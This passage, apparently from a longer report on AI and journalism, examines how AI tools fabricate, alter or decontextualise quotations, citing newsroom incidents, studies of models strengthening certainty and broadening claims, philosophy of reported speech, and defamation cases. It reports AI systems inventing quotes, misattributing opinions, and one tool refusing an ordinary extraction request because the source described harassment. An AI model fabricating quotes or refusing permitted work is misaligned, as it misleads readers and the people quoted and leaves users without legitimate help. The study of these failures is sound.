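Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini to summarize reports for his newsletter about journalism. Menno van den Bos, a journalist working for NRC, found quotes he could not verify in 15 of the newsletter's 53 posts. Vandermeersch admitted putting words into people's mouths and said he "should have presented them as paraphrases". CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), written by one of the people he misquoted, disputes that the remark about "immersive knowledge" he attributed to them was even a paraphrase. The writer searched for any occasion on which they might have made the remark and found none.

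Neither account explains whether the tool had the right text. At the Danish newspaper Berlingske, a journalist used an AI tool to summarize what experts had said in an earlier article in the paper, but the tool never received the article and invented material instead. The paper removed seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotes and suspended the journalist.

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used software library and who had blogged about an AI agent's attack on him. The reporter had wanted exact words. One of the quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog was "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the blog contains no such sentence.

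There are two explanations of how this happened. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh noted that his site blocks AI programs and guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and invented something plausible. The reporter, Benj Edwards, later gave a different account, which Tobitt reproduces. Edwards said he had asked an AI tool to extract verbatim passages from the post, but it refused because the post described harassment. He then pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase in his notes that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. Edwards's account is the better evidence because he knew what he had done and Shambaugh was guessing, although Edwards was ill at the time and was explaining a mistake he lost his job over. If his account is right, ChatGPT had the full text, and the decisive error was Edwards's failure to check which words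 were Shambaugh's. Ars Technica now forbids its reporters to use AI to extract or summarize anything they will attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase.

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects people's sense of reality, quoted the technology journalist Kara Swisher as writing, "The most sophisticated A.I. language model is like a mirror". The quotation went on to discuss morality, emptiness and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Swisher told the New York Times that she "never said that", according to FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026). The Times reported in *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* that the sections it reviewed contained more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotes. Rosenbaum acknowledged "a handful".

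Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, counts 26 quotes that did not hold up. He used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and he believes it "fixed" some of the quotes during editing. That is plausible, because a model told to improve a chapter may also change the words inside quotation marks, so a writer could lose an accurate quotation while polishing the paragraph around it. This explains the Swisher quotation less convincingly, because she denies saying anything of the sort. The manuscript went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum recalls that crude errors, such as dead links, were easy to catch, but some that read well survived.

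The Washington Post's AI podcasts show that a publisher can have the same trouble with its own reporting. In December 2025 the newspaper began offering app users audio briefings with AI-generated scripts. Tani (2025), in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, reported that the errors included invented and misattributed quotes, and that some scripts presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, later reported that more than two-thirds of the scripts had failed an internal test before the launch. The test covered the newspaper's standards in general, so the failure rate for quotations alone cannot have been higher.

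A tool that writes a whole article may have no speech to work from. In 2025 several publications removed articles by a freelancer named Victoria Goldiee after people she had quoted told a Toronto editor, Nicholas Hune-Brown, that they had never spoken to her. The editor of the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland concluded that the quotes in her article for the journal were probably fabricated. Hune-Brown thought her work read like ChatGPT's, which is some evidence that a model wrote it but not proof. If a model did write the articles, it would have had no interviews with these people to quote from.

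### Where the wrong words come from

A language model has no separate step for copying a quotation, so it has to get each word right in turn. Graham's sentence about pay cuts has 21 words. If a model had a 99% chance of copying each word correctly, independently of the others, it would have a 0.99²¹, or about 81%, chance of getting the whole sentence right. At 99.9% per word, the chance would be about 98%. Longer quotations are more likely to contain an error because they have more words to get right.

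In practice, the chance of copying each word correctly depends on the words already written. A model that has copied ten words exactly is more likely to copy the eleventh, and one that has already written "cannot withstand" has departed from Graham's sentence and may continue in its own style. That would explain why altered quotes often differ from the original throughout. We know from how these models generate text that they have no copying step. Whether this causes many errors has to be measured, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests the answer depended heavily on the model. Their results show that models misquote when given the source, but the tests compared outputs and did not examine what went wrong inside the models.

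The layout of an answer may also lead a model to produce quotations. Perplexity's answer about the Birmingham strike had a section headed "Key Quotes". Once a model has generated such a heading, quotations are by far the most probable continuation, whether or not the sources contain good ones. This is an inference from how the models work, and nobody has shown that the heading caused these errors.

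Missing sources are a simpler problem. An article may be behind a paywall or closed to AI programs, an upload may fail, or a tool may pass on only the beginning of a long transcript. Suppose an assistant received only the headline "Council leader warns library could close" and a request for her key quotes. It could easily produce something like version D, and it might produce version E. A careful reporter would reply that the quotes were not available, but assistants rarely do. They declined to answer 17 of the 3,113 questions in the EBU study, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. Training that rewards guessing may be partly responsible. The Berlingske case fits the missing-source explanation well, but the evidence is the newspaper's account, not a controlled comparison of answers with and without the source.

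A model can also draw on its memory even when it has the source, as Abbas, Zia and Windridge showed in small models by altering dates. The same plausibly happens with quotations, particularly from politicians whose other speeches are in the training data, but a test with dates does not establish this.

Some altered quotations may start with the wording of news reports. Asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had described the American tariffs as a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Radio-Canada's evaluator thought the mistake probably came from several news outlets' reports that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. If so, the journalists quoted one word accurately, and ChatGPT extended the quotation to include their next two words. This explanation is a guess, and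 the error could have come from the training data or from an article ChatGPT found when it searched the web.

AI misquotations can circulate in the same way. Shambaugh worried that the false quotes in Ars Technica had become part of the public record about him. Copies of the retracted article still exist. If a model copied the quotes from one of them, they would pass a verbatim check against the article, and only a comparison with his blog would reveal that he never wrote them.

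With recorded speech, the error may already be in the transcript before the model starts to summarise. Most tools first run speech recognition, which turns the sound into text, and then label each passage with a speaker. If the software transcribed the council leader's "isn't" as "is", the transcript would read "If the grant is renewed, we may have to close the library next year", and a model that copied it faithfully would quote her as saying the opposite of what she meant. A labelling error could do as much harm. If an opposition councillor at the same meeting called out "The library is finished" and the software assigned the line to the leader, Version E would quote a real, correctly transcribed remark word for word but attribute it to the wrong person.

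A faulty transcript can lead to a misquotation even when the model copies it exactly, because the model copies the errors too. It is unclear how often this happens in summaries, and none of the published cases above is known to have started this way.

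## When a paraphrase says the same thing as the speaker

The New York Times printed an AI summary of Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation. The summary would probably have misled readers even without the quotation marks, because it changed his meaning as well as his words. An indirect quotation only has to preserve the speaker's meaning. It is harder to check than a direct quotation because readers can't search for the exact wording.

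Philosophers of language have tried to explain what makes an indirect quotation correct, and the council leader's remark shows how much their accounts help. She said that without the grant the council might have to close the library next year, that nobody wanted this, and that she thought they would find the money. Version A reports the risk, the condition and her expectation. Version B reports that she said the library will close. Version F states the risk and the condition but does not name her.

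### What the speaker's words guarantee

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Under this test, a summary can attribute to a speaker only what her words guarantee. Many automatic faithfulness scores also rely on entailment. Version A passes the test, but Version B fails because a library that may close may also stay open.

Version F also passes, because if what she said is true, the library may close without the grant. But a reader of F cannot tell that this is a politician's assessment. Entailment does not capture this difference because it depends only on the content of the two texts, not on who vouches for it.

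A report can also pass this test while being too weak. If the council finds the money, it finds some of the money, so "She said she thought the council would find some of the money" passes, but most readers would conclude that she expected the council to fall short. A report can even pass while adding an alternative that the speaker didn't mention. "The council will find the money" entails "The council will find the money or sell the town hall", but anyone who read the second sentence in a summary would assume that she had raised the possibility of a sale.

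A paraphrase can also misreport a speaker by adding a true fact to their words. *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) gives the standard example. Galileo said that the earth moves, and the earth is the third planet from the sun, but it does not follow that Galileo said the third planet from the sun moves. Suppose the library is the most expensive building the council runs. "She said the council's most expensive building might close" refers to the right building but makes her sound as if she were talking about costs. A language model can easily make this kind of substitution using background knowledge in its parameters.

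The entailment test does not account for tone. If a reporter accused the council leader of wanting to shut libraries and she replied, "Oh yes, that's why I went into politics," her words would entail that she went into politics to shut libraries, even if she was being sarcastic. The test also cannot distinguish a warning from a threat or a reluctant concession, since she could use the same sentence for any of them. It can handle hypothetical remarks more easily, but only if it is applied to the whole passage. Suppose someone says, "Suppose we close the library. The reading group loses its room." Applied to the second sentence alone, the test would accept a summary that says the group will lose its room, which turns a supposition into a prediction.

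### Samesaying

The philosopher Davidson (1968) offered a different account in *On Saying That*. As Biro (2021) explains it in *What Galileo Said*, "Galileo said that the Earth moves" is two sentences: "Galileo said that. The Earth moves." The word "that" points to the reporter's own utterance of the second sentence. The report is correct if Galileo once uttered something that "meant in his mouth" what the second sentence means in the reporter's. Davidson called two speakers related in this way samesayers.

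Biro stresses that samesaying relates utterances, not sentences, so the two sentences need not be synonymous. What words such as "we" and "next year" refer to depends on who uses them and when. If the council leader spoke in December and a model summarizes the interview in January, it has to change "next year" to "this year" to say the same thing, because keeping "next year" would put the closure a year too late.

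In version A, the reporter and the council leader are samesayers, or very nearly, but in version B they are not. Davidson's account does not apply to version F, which does not attribute a statement to anyone. The account does rule out the weak report about finding "some of the money", which would pass a test based on entailment.

Samesaying explains what an indirect quotation claims but doesn't provide a way to check it, because it doesn't specify how close the two meanings have to be. A Spanish broadcaster, RTVE, objected when ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience". According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, the source had suggested that he lacked "preparation", which RTVE's evaluator called "a very relevant nuance". The difference matters because a young politician can be blamed for being unprepared but hardly for being inexperienced. Another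 editor might still have accepted "experience" in a one-line summary of the election. Cresswell (2000), in *How Do We Know What Galileo Said?*, concluded that samesaying is pragmatic rather than semantic, which would mean that it depends on the situation in which people use the words as well as on what the words mean.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore go further. They argue that ordinary correct reports often depart widely from the content of the speaker's sentence, depending on what the reporter and the audience already know and want to find out. If a neighbour asks whether the library is closing, "She said probably not" is a good answer. The council leader never said this, and her words do not entail it, since the council could find the money and still close the library for some other reason. But the neighbour has learned whether she thinks the library will close.

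Some evidence suggests that people accept loose reports of written sources too. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a language model use a checklist to grade 40 answers that human annotators had judged faithful to their source passages. One item ruled out conclusions and generalizations that went beyond what the source directly supported, and 21 or 22 of the 40 answers failed it, depending on the run. A strict rule would therefore reject many reports that careful readers accept.

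Still, Cappelen and Lepore were describing how people talk, and their view allows many paraphrases while giving a summarizer little help in choosing among them. "Probably not" works because the speaker knows what the neighbour is asking. But anyone might read a model's summary of a council meeting in the public record, including a librarian who is deciding whether to look for another job and would want to hear about the grant. Version B fails even under this generous view, because "will close" would probably mislead any audience.

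### The speaker's own verdict

A simpler idea is to ask the speaker. If the council leader would accept the summary as a report of what she said, it seems odd for anyone else to object. She would probably accept A and would certainly reject B. She might also accept F, and could prefer it because it doesn't attach her name to the bad news.

Speakers also reject accurate reports. If version A appeared under an alarming headline and angry residents filled the next council meeting, the leader might well insist that she had never suggested closing the library, even though the recording would show that she had. Her objection is a good reason to check the recording again, but it doesn't by itself prove that the paraphrase is wrong.

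Others accept inaccurate reports, particularly ones that flatter them. Leo Durocher adopted "Nice guys finish last" as his motto although he had not said it, and members of Congress in the 1950s let reporters compose statements for them. People may be just as relaxed about what a language model writes in their name. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily. These heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without the model did, but were about as satisfied with them.

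Their essays were also 69% more likely to stay neutral than those of people who wrote unaided. The results show that people can be satisfied with a text without recognizing their own voice in it. They do not prove that using the model led anyone to abandon an opinion, because participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm view may have been more willing to let it write.

### Dropped hedges and conditions

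Checking for entailment works best on dropped hedges and conditions, the most familiar kind of distortion, and it catches the one in version B. The radiology example from Belem and colleagues lost its hedge in the same way. They measured how often models change the certainty of a statement when they rewrite it.

Five models paraphrased each of 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, or rewrote it for a different reader. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. People agree only weakly on such judgments, but on a sample of 240 pairs, the model matched the human consensus better than the average human annotator did.

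| Task | Rewrites that changed the certainty, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% to 64.0% |
| Rewrite it as New York Times news | 44.3% to 75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3% to 38.3% |
| Simplify it for a patient | 12.5% to 26.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 raised the certainty of statements 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both fields. Llama 3.3, however, more often lowered the certainty of the radiology sentences. For the scientific findings, the researchers found no meaningful correlation between a model's prior confidence in a claim and its tendency to strengthen that claim.

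Journalists also drop hedges. When Belem and colleagues applied the same measure to news sentences that people had written about these findings, 23.9% differed in certainty from the original. That is well below the rate for any of the models, but the comparison is rough because the journalists had other material to work from and had not received the same instructions. Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of its news rewrites, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

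Most of these tests involved single sentences. The researchers also had models rework 500 whole abstracts, including by summarizing them, and found that certainty had changed in 15% to 25% of the claims they could match to the original. Certainty increased 3 to 11 times as often as it decreased. The imbalance is striking, but the figures are less secure because the researchers had not checked this version of the measure against human judgments.

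Repeated paraphrasing can make the distortion worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An organization does something similar when it summarizes its meetings, then summarizes those summaries for a quarterly report.

A model asked only to fix grammar can still change a writer's meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, together with an expert's feedback. One student had written that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped "perhaps". The edited sentence still concludes that America is not ready, but the reason now supports the opposite conclusion.

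The study does not report how many essays were reversed like this. It mainly measured the distance between drafts in a numerical representation of their meaning. By that measure, the models moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. Some of the movement may have come from the expert's feedback, which dealt with arguments as well as grammar. Even edits meant to be minimal removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns, which is more relevant to reported speech. For example, cutting "I think" from "I think we'll find the money" removes one of its two pronouns and turns the sentence into a promise.

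### Widened scope

A summary can keep every "may" and still extend a claim to people or places that the speaker did not mention. If a speaker was talking only about one town's grant, "She said councils may have to close libraries next year" would wrongly present the problem as national. ChatGPT made this sort of mistake when the BBC asked it about bird flu, giving the seven human cases in the UK as the total for "the UK and Europe".

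Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for broadened conclusions in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without saying how many or which members, used the present tense, or recommended an action. One study in their sample found that the drug dulaglutide, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 summarized it as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omitted the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

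Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, as did 31 of the summaries of those abstracts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 by DeepSeek, 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 89 by Llama 3.3. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of full articles as in summaries that medical experts had written for a professional digest.

A prompt telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies backfired, nearly doubling the overall odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's figure rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. But when Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty, the share of news rewrites with changed certainty fell from 64% to 42%. Naming what has to stay the same may help, but this is a guess, because the models and measures also differed.

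The two studies also differ on the effect of randomness. Models usually pick each token partly at random, and users with the right access can turn this off. Doing so reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% in the earlier study but made changes in certainty more common in the later one, so it isn't a reliable way to keep a paraphrase faithful.

The rates that Peters and Chin-Yee found cannot be applied directly to summaries of speech, because they include changes of tense. Peters and Chin-Yee counted "coffee does not increase" as broader than "coffee did not increase", which makes sense for experimental results. In an indirect quotation, however, English grammar shifts the tense after "said", which is how "may" became "might" in version A. The other two kinds of widening can also occur in summaries of speech. If a speaker describes what worked in one school, a summary widens the claim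 by reporting that it works in schools generally or that others should adopt it.

### Reporting verbs

Changing "said" to another verb can misrepresent a speaker even if the rest of the sentence stays the same. "She admitted that the library might close" implies that the risk was real and that she was reluctant to mention it. "She claimed that the library might close" suggests that she could be exaggerating, perhaps to put pressure on whoever awards the grant. Her two sentences support neither reading, but an entailment check on the content alone would pass both paraphrases.

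"Said" is the safe choice but not always the most accurate one. If she had denied for ten minutes that the library was at risk and then given way, "admitted" would convey something true that "said" leaves out. The interview must support the verb as well as the rest of the sentence, and that support is often in the question or an earlier answer. A model that receives only her reply has no basis for a stronger verb than "said".

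When Belem and colleagues read the news rewrites, they also noticed that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tended to use the phrasing of science journalism, such as saying that researchers have "discovered" something. People can only discover what is true, so using the verb endorses the finding as well as reporting it. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' own verbs, and it also changed the certainty of claims least often in this task. The researchers did not count the verbs, so they have not shown that verb choice explains the difference.

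### Opinions restated as facts

Version F leaves out the speaker, as Copilot did when it presented the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra's praise of NATO as fact. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, the answer also included the claim that membership "is considered an effective defense against external threats". The phrase "is considered" hints that this is somebody's view, but it suggests wide agreement when the source was one politician. Czech Radio's evaluator described the whole text as highly misleading.

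Asking whether Vondra would accept the paraphrase may not reveal the missing attribution, since he might have been pleased to see his opinion stated so firmly. Asking whether his remarks entail the paraphrase won't reveal it either, if Copilot kept to their content. But without the attribution, readers can't judge the opinion by its source. Calling NATO's security guarantees the best in modern history is an evaluation, and it carries a different weight from a politician than from a military historian. Adding the three words "according to Vondra" would have told readers whose evaluation it was.

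Sometimes the missing name conceals a dispute. Copilot told Radio-Canada that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, and the broadcaster's evaluator pointed out that several economists had refuted it. With "the White House says" in front, the sentence would have been an accurate report of a contested claim. (Print journalism has its own version of the problem: the US Supreme Court case *Time v. Pape* arose from a magazine summary that left out that its facts were allegations.)

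A summary can also attribute a claim to a source that did not make it. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among critics who argue that Viktor Orbán's reforms have undermined democratic institutions in Hungary. The opinion was not SVT's, and SVT's evaluator found the answer "deeply troubling". In an answer for the Finnish broadcaster Yle, ChatGPT stated that the reporter Janne Toivonen "writes that" Orbán has restricted media freedom and weakened the independence of the judiciary. Toivonen's article does not discuss the independence of the judiciary. Many other writers have made that criticism, so it probably would not have surprised a reader who knew the subject.

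### Meetings and debates

Hedges in scientific abstracts and radiology reports are deliberate, whereas people speaking at a council meeting often say "I think" to be polite or to gain time, and a summary can sometimes drop it harmlessly. Intonation might show why a speaker said it, but a transcript does not record intonation. Belem and colleagues also found fewer changes in radiology than in science, possibly because a model has no prior information about an individual patient. It may also lack information about one town's library. It seems reasonable to expect models to strengthen what speakers say, but not to expect any particular percentage.

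Research on meetings supports this. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenAI models on transcripts of 20 product design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions. Their system generated questions that a participant might plausibly ask, scored the answers against the transcript, and used the results to choose harder questions. GPT-5.2-chat gave unfaithful or incomplete answers to 5.2% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini to 15.3%. The researchers then sorted the 1,049 failures by type. The table illustrates the six types listed with invented examples of how a model might misreport the council leader.

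| Type of failure | Share of failures | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident paraphrase | 27.3% | She says "it's looking tight", and the answer says the council cannot afford the library |
| Unjustified number or complete list | 16.9% | She mentions branch libraries, and the answer says "all three branches" |
| Wrong speaker | 16.0% | The answer credits her with an opponent's warning |
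| Overstated finality | 13.4% | The answer says the council has decided to close the library |
| Invented or over-specified task | 10.4% | The answer says she will apply for a new grant by Friday |
| Wrong motive | 4.0% | The answer says she wants to close it because few people use it |

The largest group of failures arises because people in a meeting say "this" or "too great" and rely on the others to know what they mean, which rarely happens in edited prose. The model picks one interpretation and states it as fact. Overstated finality and invented tasks are changes of speech act, where the summary reports a discussion as a decision or thinking aloud as a commitment. Together these two make up nearly a quarter of the failures, so entailment's trouble with speech acts matters in practice.

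The failure rates are probably higher than a normal user would see, because the system was searching for mistakes. On five of the transcripts, it found mistakes in 7.1% of answers when it planned its questions and in 2.9% when it chose the type of question at random. A model from the GPT-5.2 family also did the scoring. The rates are also for answers to specific questions, whereas a summarizer can leave out a vague remark.

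Parliamentary sessions produced fewer failures than design meetings, 3.4% compared with 7.0% for GPT-5.2-chat, perhaps because members speak formally and take turns. Summaries of debates also do not represent all speakers equally well. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* reports a test of five models on 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Four of the models represented some speakers less accurately than others because of when they spoke. The Claude models favoured early speakers, while two small open models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured late ones and left out many of those in the middle. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce the bias.

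A summary can also report individual speakers correctly but distort the debate by keeping the supporters' arguments and dropping the objections. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues tried to measure this on two European Parliament debates in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026). They mapped which arguments supported or attacked each provision and gave the provision a strength between 0 and 1. The strength is 0.5 + 0.5(*s* − *a*), where *s* is the combined support and *a* is the combined opposition, so an evenly contested provision scores 0.5. They then did the same for summaries of the debates by two Claude models.

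One provision called for continuing a programme to improve EU regulation. It scored 0.47 in the debate, which indicates slight net opposition, but 0.89 in Claude Haiku's summary, where it appeared to have almost everyone's approval. The larger Claude Sonnet came much closer, at 0.54. Across both debates, the summaries kept only 19% to 53% of provisions on the same side of 0.5. That range makes the summaries look worse than they were, because it counts Sonnet's move from 0.47 to 0.54, which few readers would notice, as a change of side. Haiku's jump is more serious, but the scores may be inaccurate, because a language model also drew the maps, and in a separate test it classified only 68% of the relations between arguments correctly.

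## Exact words that mislead

Version C, "we may have to close the library next year", uses the council leader's exact words, so it passes any check on its wording. But it omits that closure depended on losing a grant and that she thought the council would find the money. Someone who reads only C will probably conclude that she is preparing the town for a closure.

Media scholars use the term contextomy for quoting words out of context in a way that changes what the speaker meant. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) studied it in Korean news. In one headline, a financial expert warned that a debt crisis like Greece's was on the horizon, but in the article the expert had said that the country might end up like Greece if it did not maintain its fiscal health. Annotators compared 1,600 headline quotes with the quotes in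 the articles and judged that 814 had changed the meaning.

All 1,600 differed in wording from the articles, because the researchers had excluded any headline quote that appeared word for word in the article, reasoning that a simple text search could handle it. They would therefore have excluded a headline consisting of version C, even though it drops a condition just as the Greek headline does.

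### Every summary omits something

Version C has an obvious defence, since summaries have to leave things out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news into eight types, including missing background and missing viewpoints. It reports that real news simplified complex issues more often than misinformation did, so counting omissions is a poor way to tell a fair summary from a misleading one.

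Under a more useful criterion, an omission counts as misrepresentation if restoring the missing words would change what a reasonable reader thinks the speaker believes. To apply it, an evaluator writes down the position that someone who had read only the summary would attribute to the speaker, then restores the words and repeats the exercise.

In version C, restoring "If the grant isn't renewed" changes the leader's position from "the library may close" to "the library may close if we lose the grant", so that omission matters. Restoring "Nobody here wants that" changes much less, because "have to" already suggests reluctance, so a summarizer could leave it out. Version A includes both the condition and her expectation in 17 words, compared with her 25.

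*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) applies a similar comparison to news previews. Its dataset was built with simulated readers to find previews that give a different impression from the full context. The misleading omissions were mostly local, such as a missing piece of background, and seldom reframed the whole story. This suggests that restoring a few words would often correct the impression.

The criterion does not depend on why someone left the words out, so it applies to both a hostile editor and a computer program. But words can be left out in several ways, and each needs a different check.

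### Selecting and cutting

Version C misleads by selection, because the summarizer takes one passage and leaves the rest. Checking for this means reading whatever else the speaker said on the same subject, looking for a condition or a change of mind. For C, that means reading the clause before the passage and the sentence after it. In a two-hour council meeting, the change of mind might come an hour later, and a model that received only half the transcript could not find it.

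Cutting removes words from inside a passage. Careful writers mark the gap with an ellipsis, which tells readers that something is missing but not what it was. Consider this version of the council leader's remark:

> "we … have to close the library next year"

The quotation omits only "may" from her words and correctly marks the gap with an ellipsis, but it now presents closure as certain, as version B does. The program that Zhang, Chen and colleagues used to check models' quotes allowed an ellipsis in the middle, so it would accept this quotation but reject the same one without the ellipsis.

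You can check a cut by restoring the missing words and comparing the two versions. Removing an "um" without marking the cut passes, regardless of newsroom rules, because restoring it would not change anyone's view of the speaker's position. The cut in "We may have to close the library next year … I think we'll find the money" also passes.

### Removing the frame: Price v. Stossel

People often say things that they do not mean as their own view. They tell stories, joke, and repeat what their opponents say, and they signal this with a few words or a tone of voice. If the council leader had told the reporter, "My opponents will tell you the library is finished", a summary could quote her as saying "the library is finished" without changing a word, and so present the claim as her own. The writer can prevent this by looking back through the source for whatever shows whose view the words express,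 and restoring it. With sarcasm, the only signal may have been the speaker's tone of voice, which the writer then has to describe.

In March 2007, the American broadcaster ABC quoted a sermon without its framing context in a report on wealthy preachers for its programme *20/20*. A member of the minister Frederick Price's congregation said she believed her money was going to excellent use. The correspondent, John Stossel, continued, "And yet her pastor, Fred Price, boasts that", and the report cut to Price preaching. "I live in a 25-room mansion. I have my own $6 million yacht," he said, and went on to list a private jet, a helicopter and seven luxury cars. Stossel commented that at least Price told people about it.

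Price had been speaking as a character in a parable, a man who had many possessions but lived an unfulfilled life without faith. After Price complained, Stossel apologized and told viewers that ABC had used the quote out of context. Price sued for defamation.

A federal trial court dismissed the case because it considered the clip substantially true. Price was rich. He had a $4.6 million house and a Rolls-Royce, travelled in a jet that his church owned, and had talked publicly about his prosperity. An appeals court reversed the decision on the clip. Judge Schroeder (2010), in *Price v. Stossel*, explained that the trial court had wrongly compared the clip with Price's possessions. It should have compared what the clip conveyed with what Price's words meant in the sermon. By that comparison, the clip had materially changed his meaning, which is the US legal test for a false quotation.

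The decision relies on the difference between a claim about the world and a claim about a person. ABC's clip gave a roughly accurate impression of Price's wealth but wrongly showed him boasting about it. Schroeder noted that an invented quotation can damage someone's reputation even if it states a true fact, because having said it may suggest an unattractive attitude. The court decided that Price could probably prove the clip false, but it expressed no opinion on ABC's intent or on whether the clip had harmed him.

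ABC asked the court to reconsider. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), ABC argued that the judges should also have considered Price's many other public statements about his wealth. The court refused. ABC's argument has some force, since viewers who concluded that Price liked to talk about his money were right. But they drew that conclusion from a sermon in which he did not talk about his money. To show him boasting, ABC could have quoted him from an occasion when he did.

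### Splicing: the Panorama edit

A splice joins passages a speaker said at different times. In October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast a twelve-second clip of the speech Donald Trump gave on 6 January 2021, before his supporters stormed the Capitol. In the clip, Trump says, "We're going to walk down to the Capitol and I'll be there with you", and then immediately, "And we fight. We fight like hell".

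The law professor Jonathan Turley (2026), in *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC*, compares the clip with the original passages, which were 55 minutes apart. In the speech, Trump followed his mention of the Capitol with "we're going to cheer on our brave senators and congressmen and women". The line about fighting followed a remark that something was "really wrong". "I'll be there with you" came before the mention of the Capitol, so the clip's opening sentence seems to be a splice as well.

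A writer can check a splice by quoting the passages separately and stating how far apart they were. Trump said that he and the crowd would walk to the Capitol, and 55 minutes later he said "we fight like hell". Viewers shown the remarks this way could still have connected them, but they would have made the connection themselves. Ponsford (2025) reports in *BBC apologises to Trump but offers five reasons why it won't pay* that the BBC accepted its edit had given "the mistaken impression that President Trump had made a direct call for violent action". The BBC's director-general and its head of news both resigned.

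Trump has also claimed that the BBC used AI to put words in his mouth. This is false. The clip misled viewers, but the words in it were his own.

Splices can also be harmless. A headline in the Korean collection combined "Prison-like conditions" and "Poor food" from two complaints about life in Sapporo. The annotators judged that the headline kept the speaker's meaning, but Song and colleagues' program flagged it as a distortion because the program compared each headline with only one quote at a time.

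The BBC apologized but denied defaming Trump, who sued it in Florida in December 2025 for $10 billion. It argued, among other things, that the film as a whole was balanced. That may be true, but hearing from Trump's supporters would not tell viewers that two parts of his speech were nearly an hour apart. The BBC also described the clip as ordinary editing to condense a seventy-minute speech. Judge Jeffrey Kuntz rejected this on 10 November 2026, writing, "This was not trimming around the edges but creating something different". He let the defamation claim proceed and dismissed a claim of unfair business practices, but did not rule on the merits, according to ABC News' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026).

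The trial is due to begin on 3 May 2027, and Trump must give evidence to the BBC's lawyers by 22 January, according to *Trump granted delay in $10 billion BBC lawsuit deposition* (Sanders, 2026). The BBC plans to base its defence on Trump's state of mind before the speech, and says that to win he must prove he did not incite the riot. Like ABC's argument about Price's wealth, this defence compares the broadcast with facts about the man rather than with his words. Even if it succeeds in court, it would not make the clip an accurate report of the speech.

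### Summaries made of copied sentences

An extractive summary selects passages from its source and splices them together. Copying seems to rule out misquotation, and Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) tested in *Extractive is not Faithful* whether it also makes a summary faithful. Two annotators examined each of 1,600 summaries, which 16 extractive systems had produced from 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, and found at least one of five types of problem in 30.3% of them.

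Four of the examples below come from an article about an Indian army team that planned to collect rubbish on Mount Everest. Coreference is the link between a word such as "that" or "she" and what it refers to. Discourse here means the connection between neighbouring pieces of text.

| Problem | Share of summaries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | 3.9% | "That's why" the team is going now refers to most climbers failing to reach the top, because the summary has dropped the sentences about rubbish |
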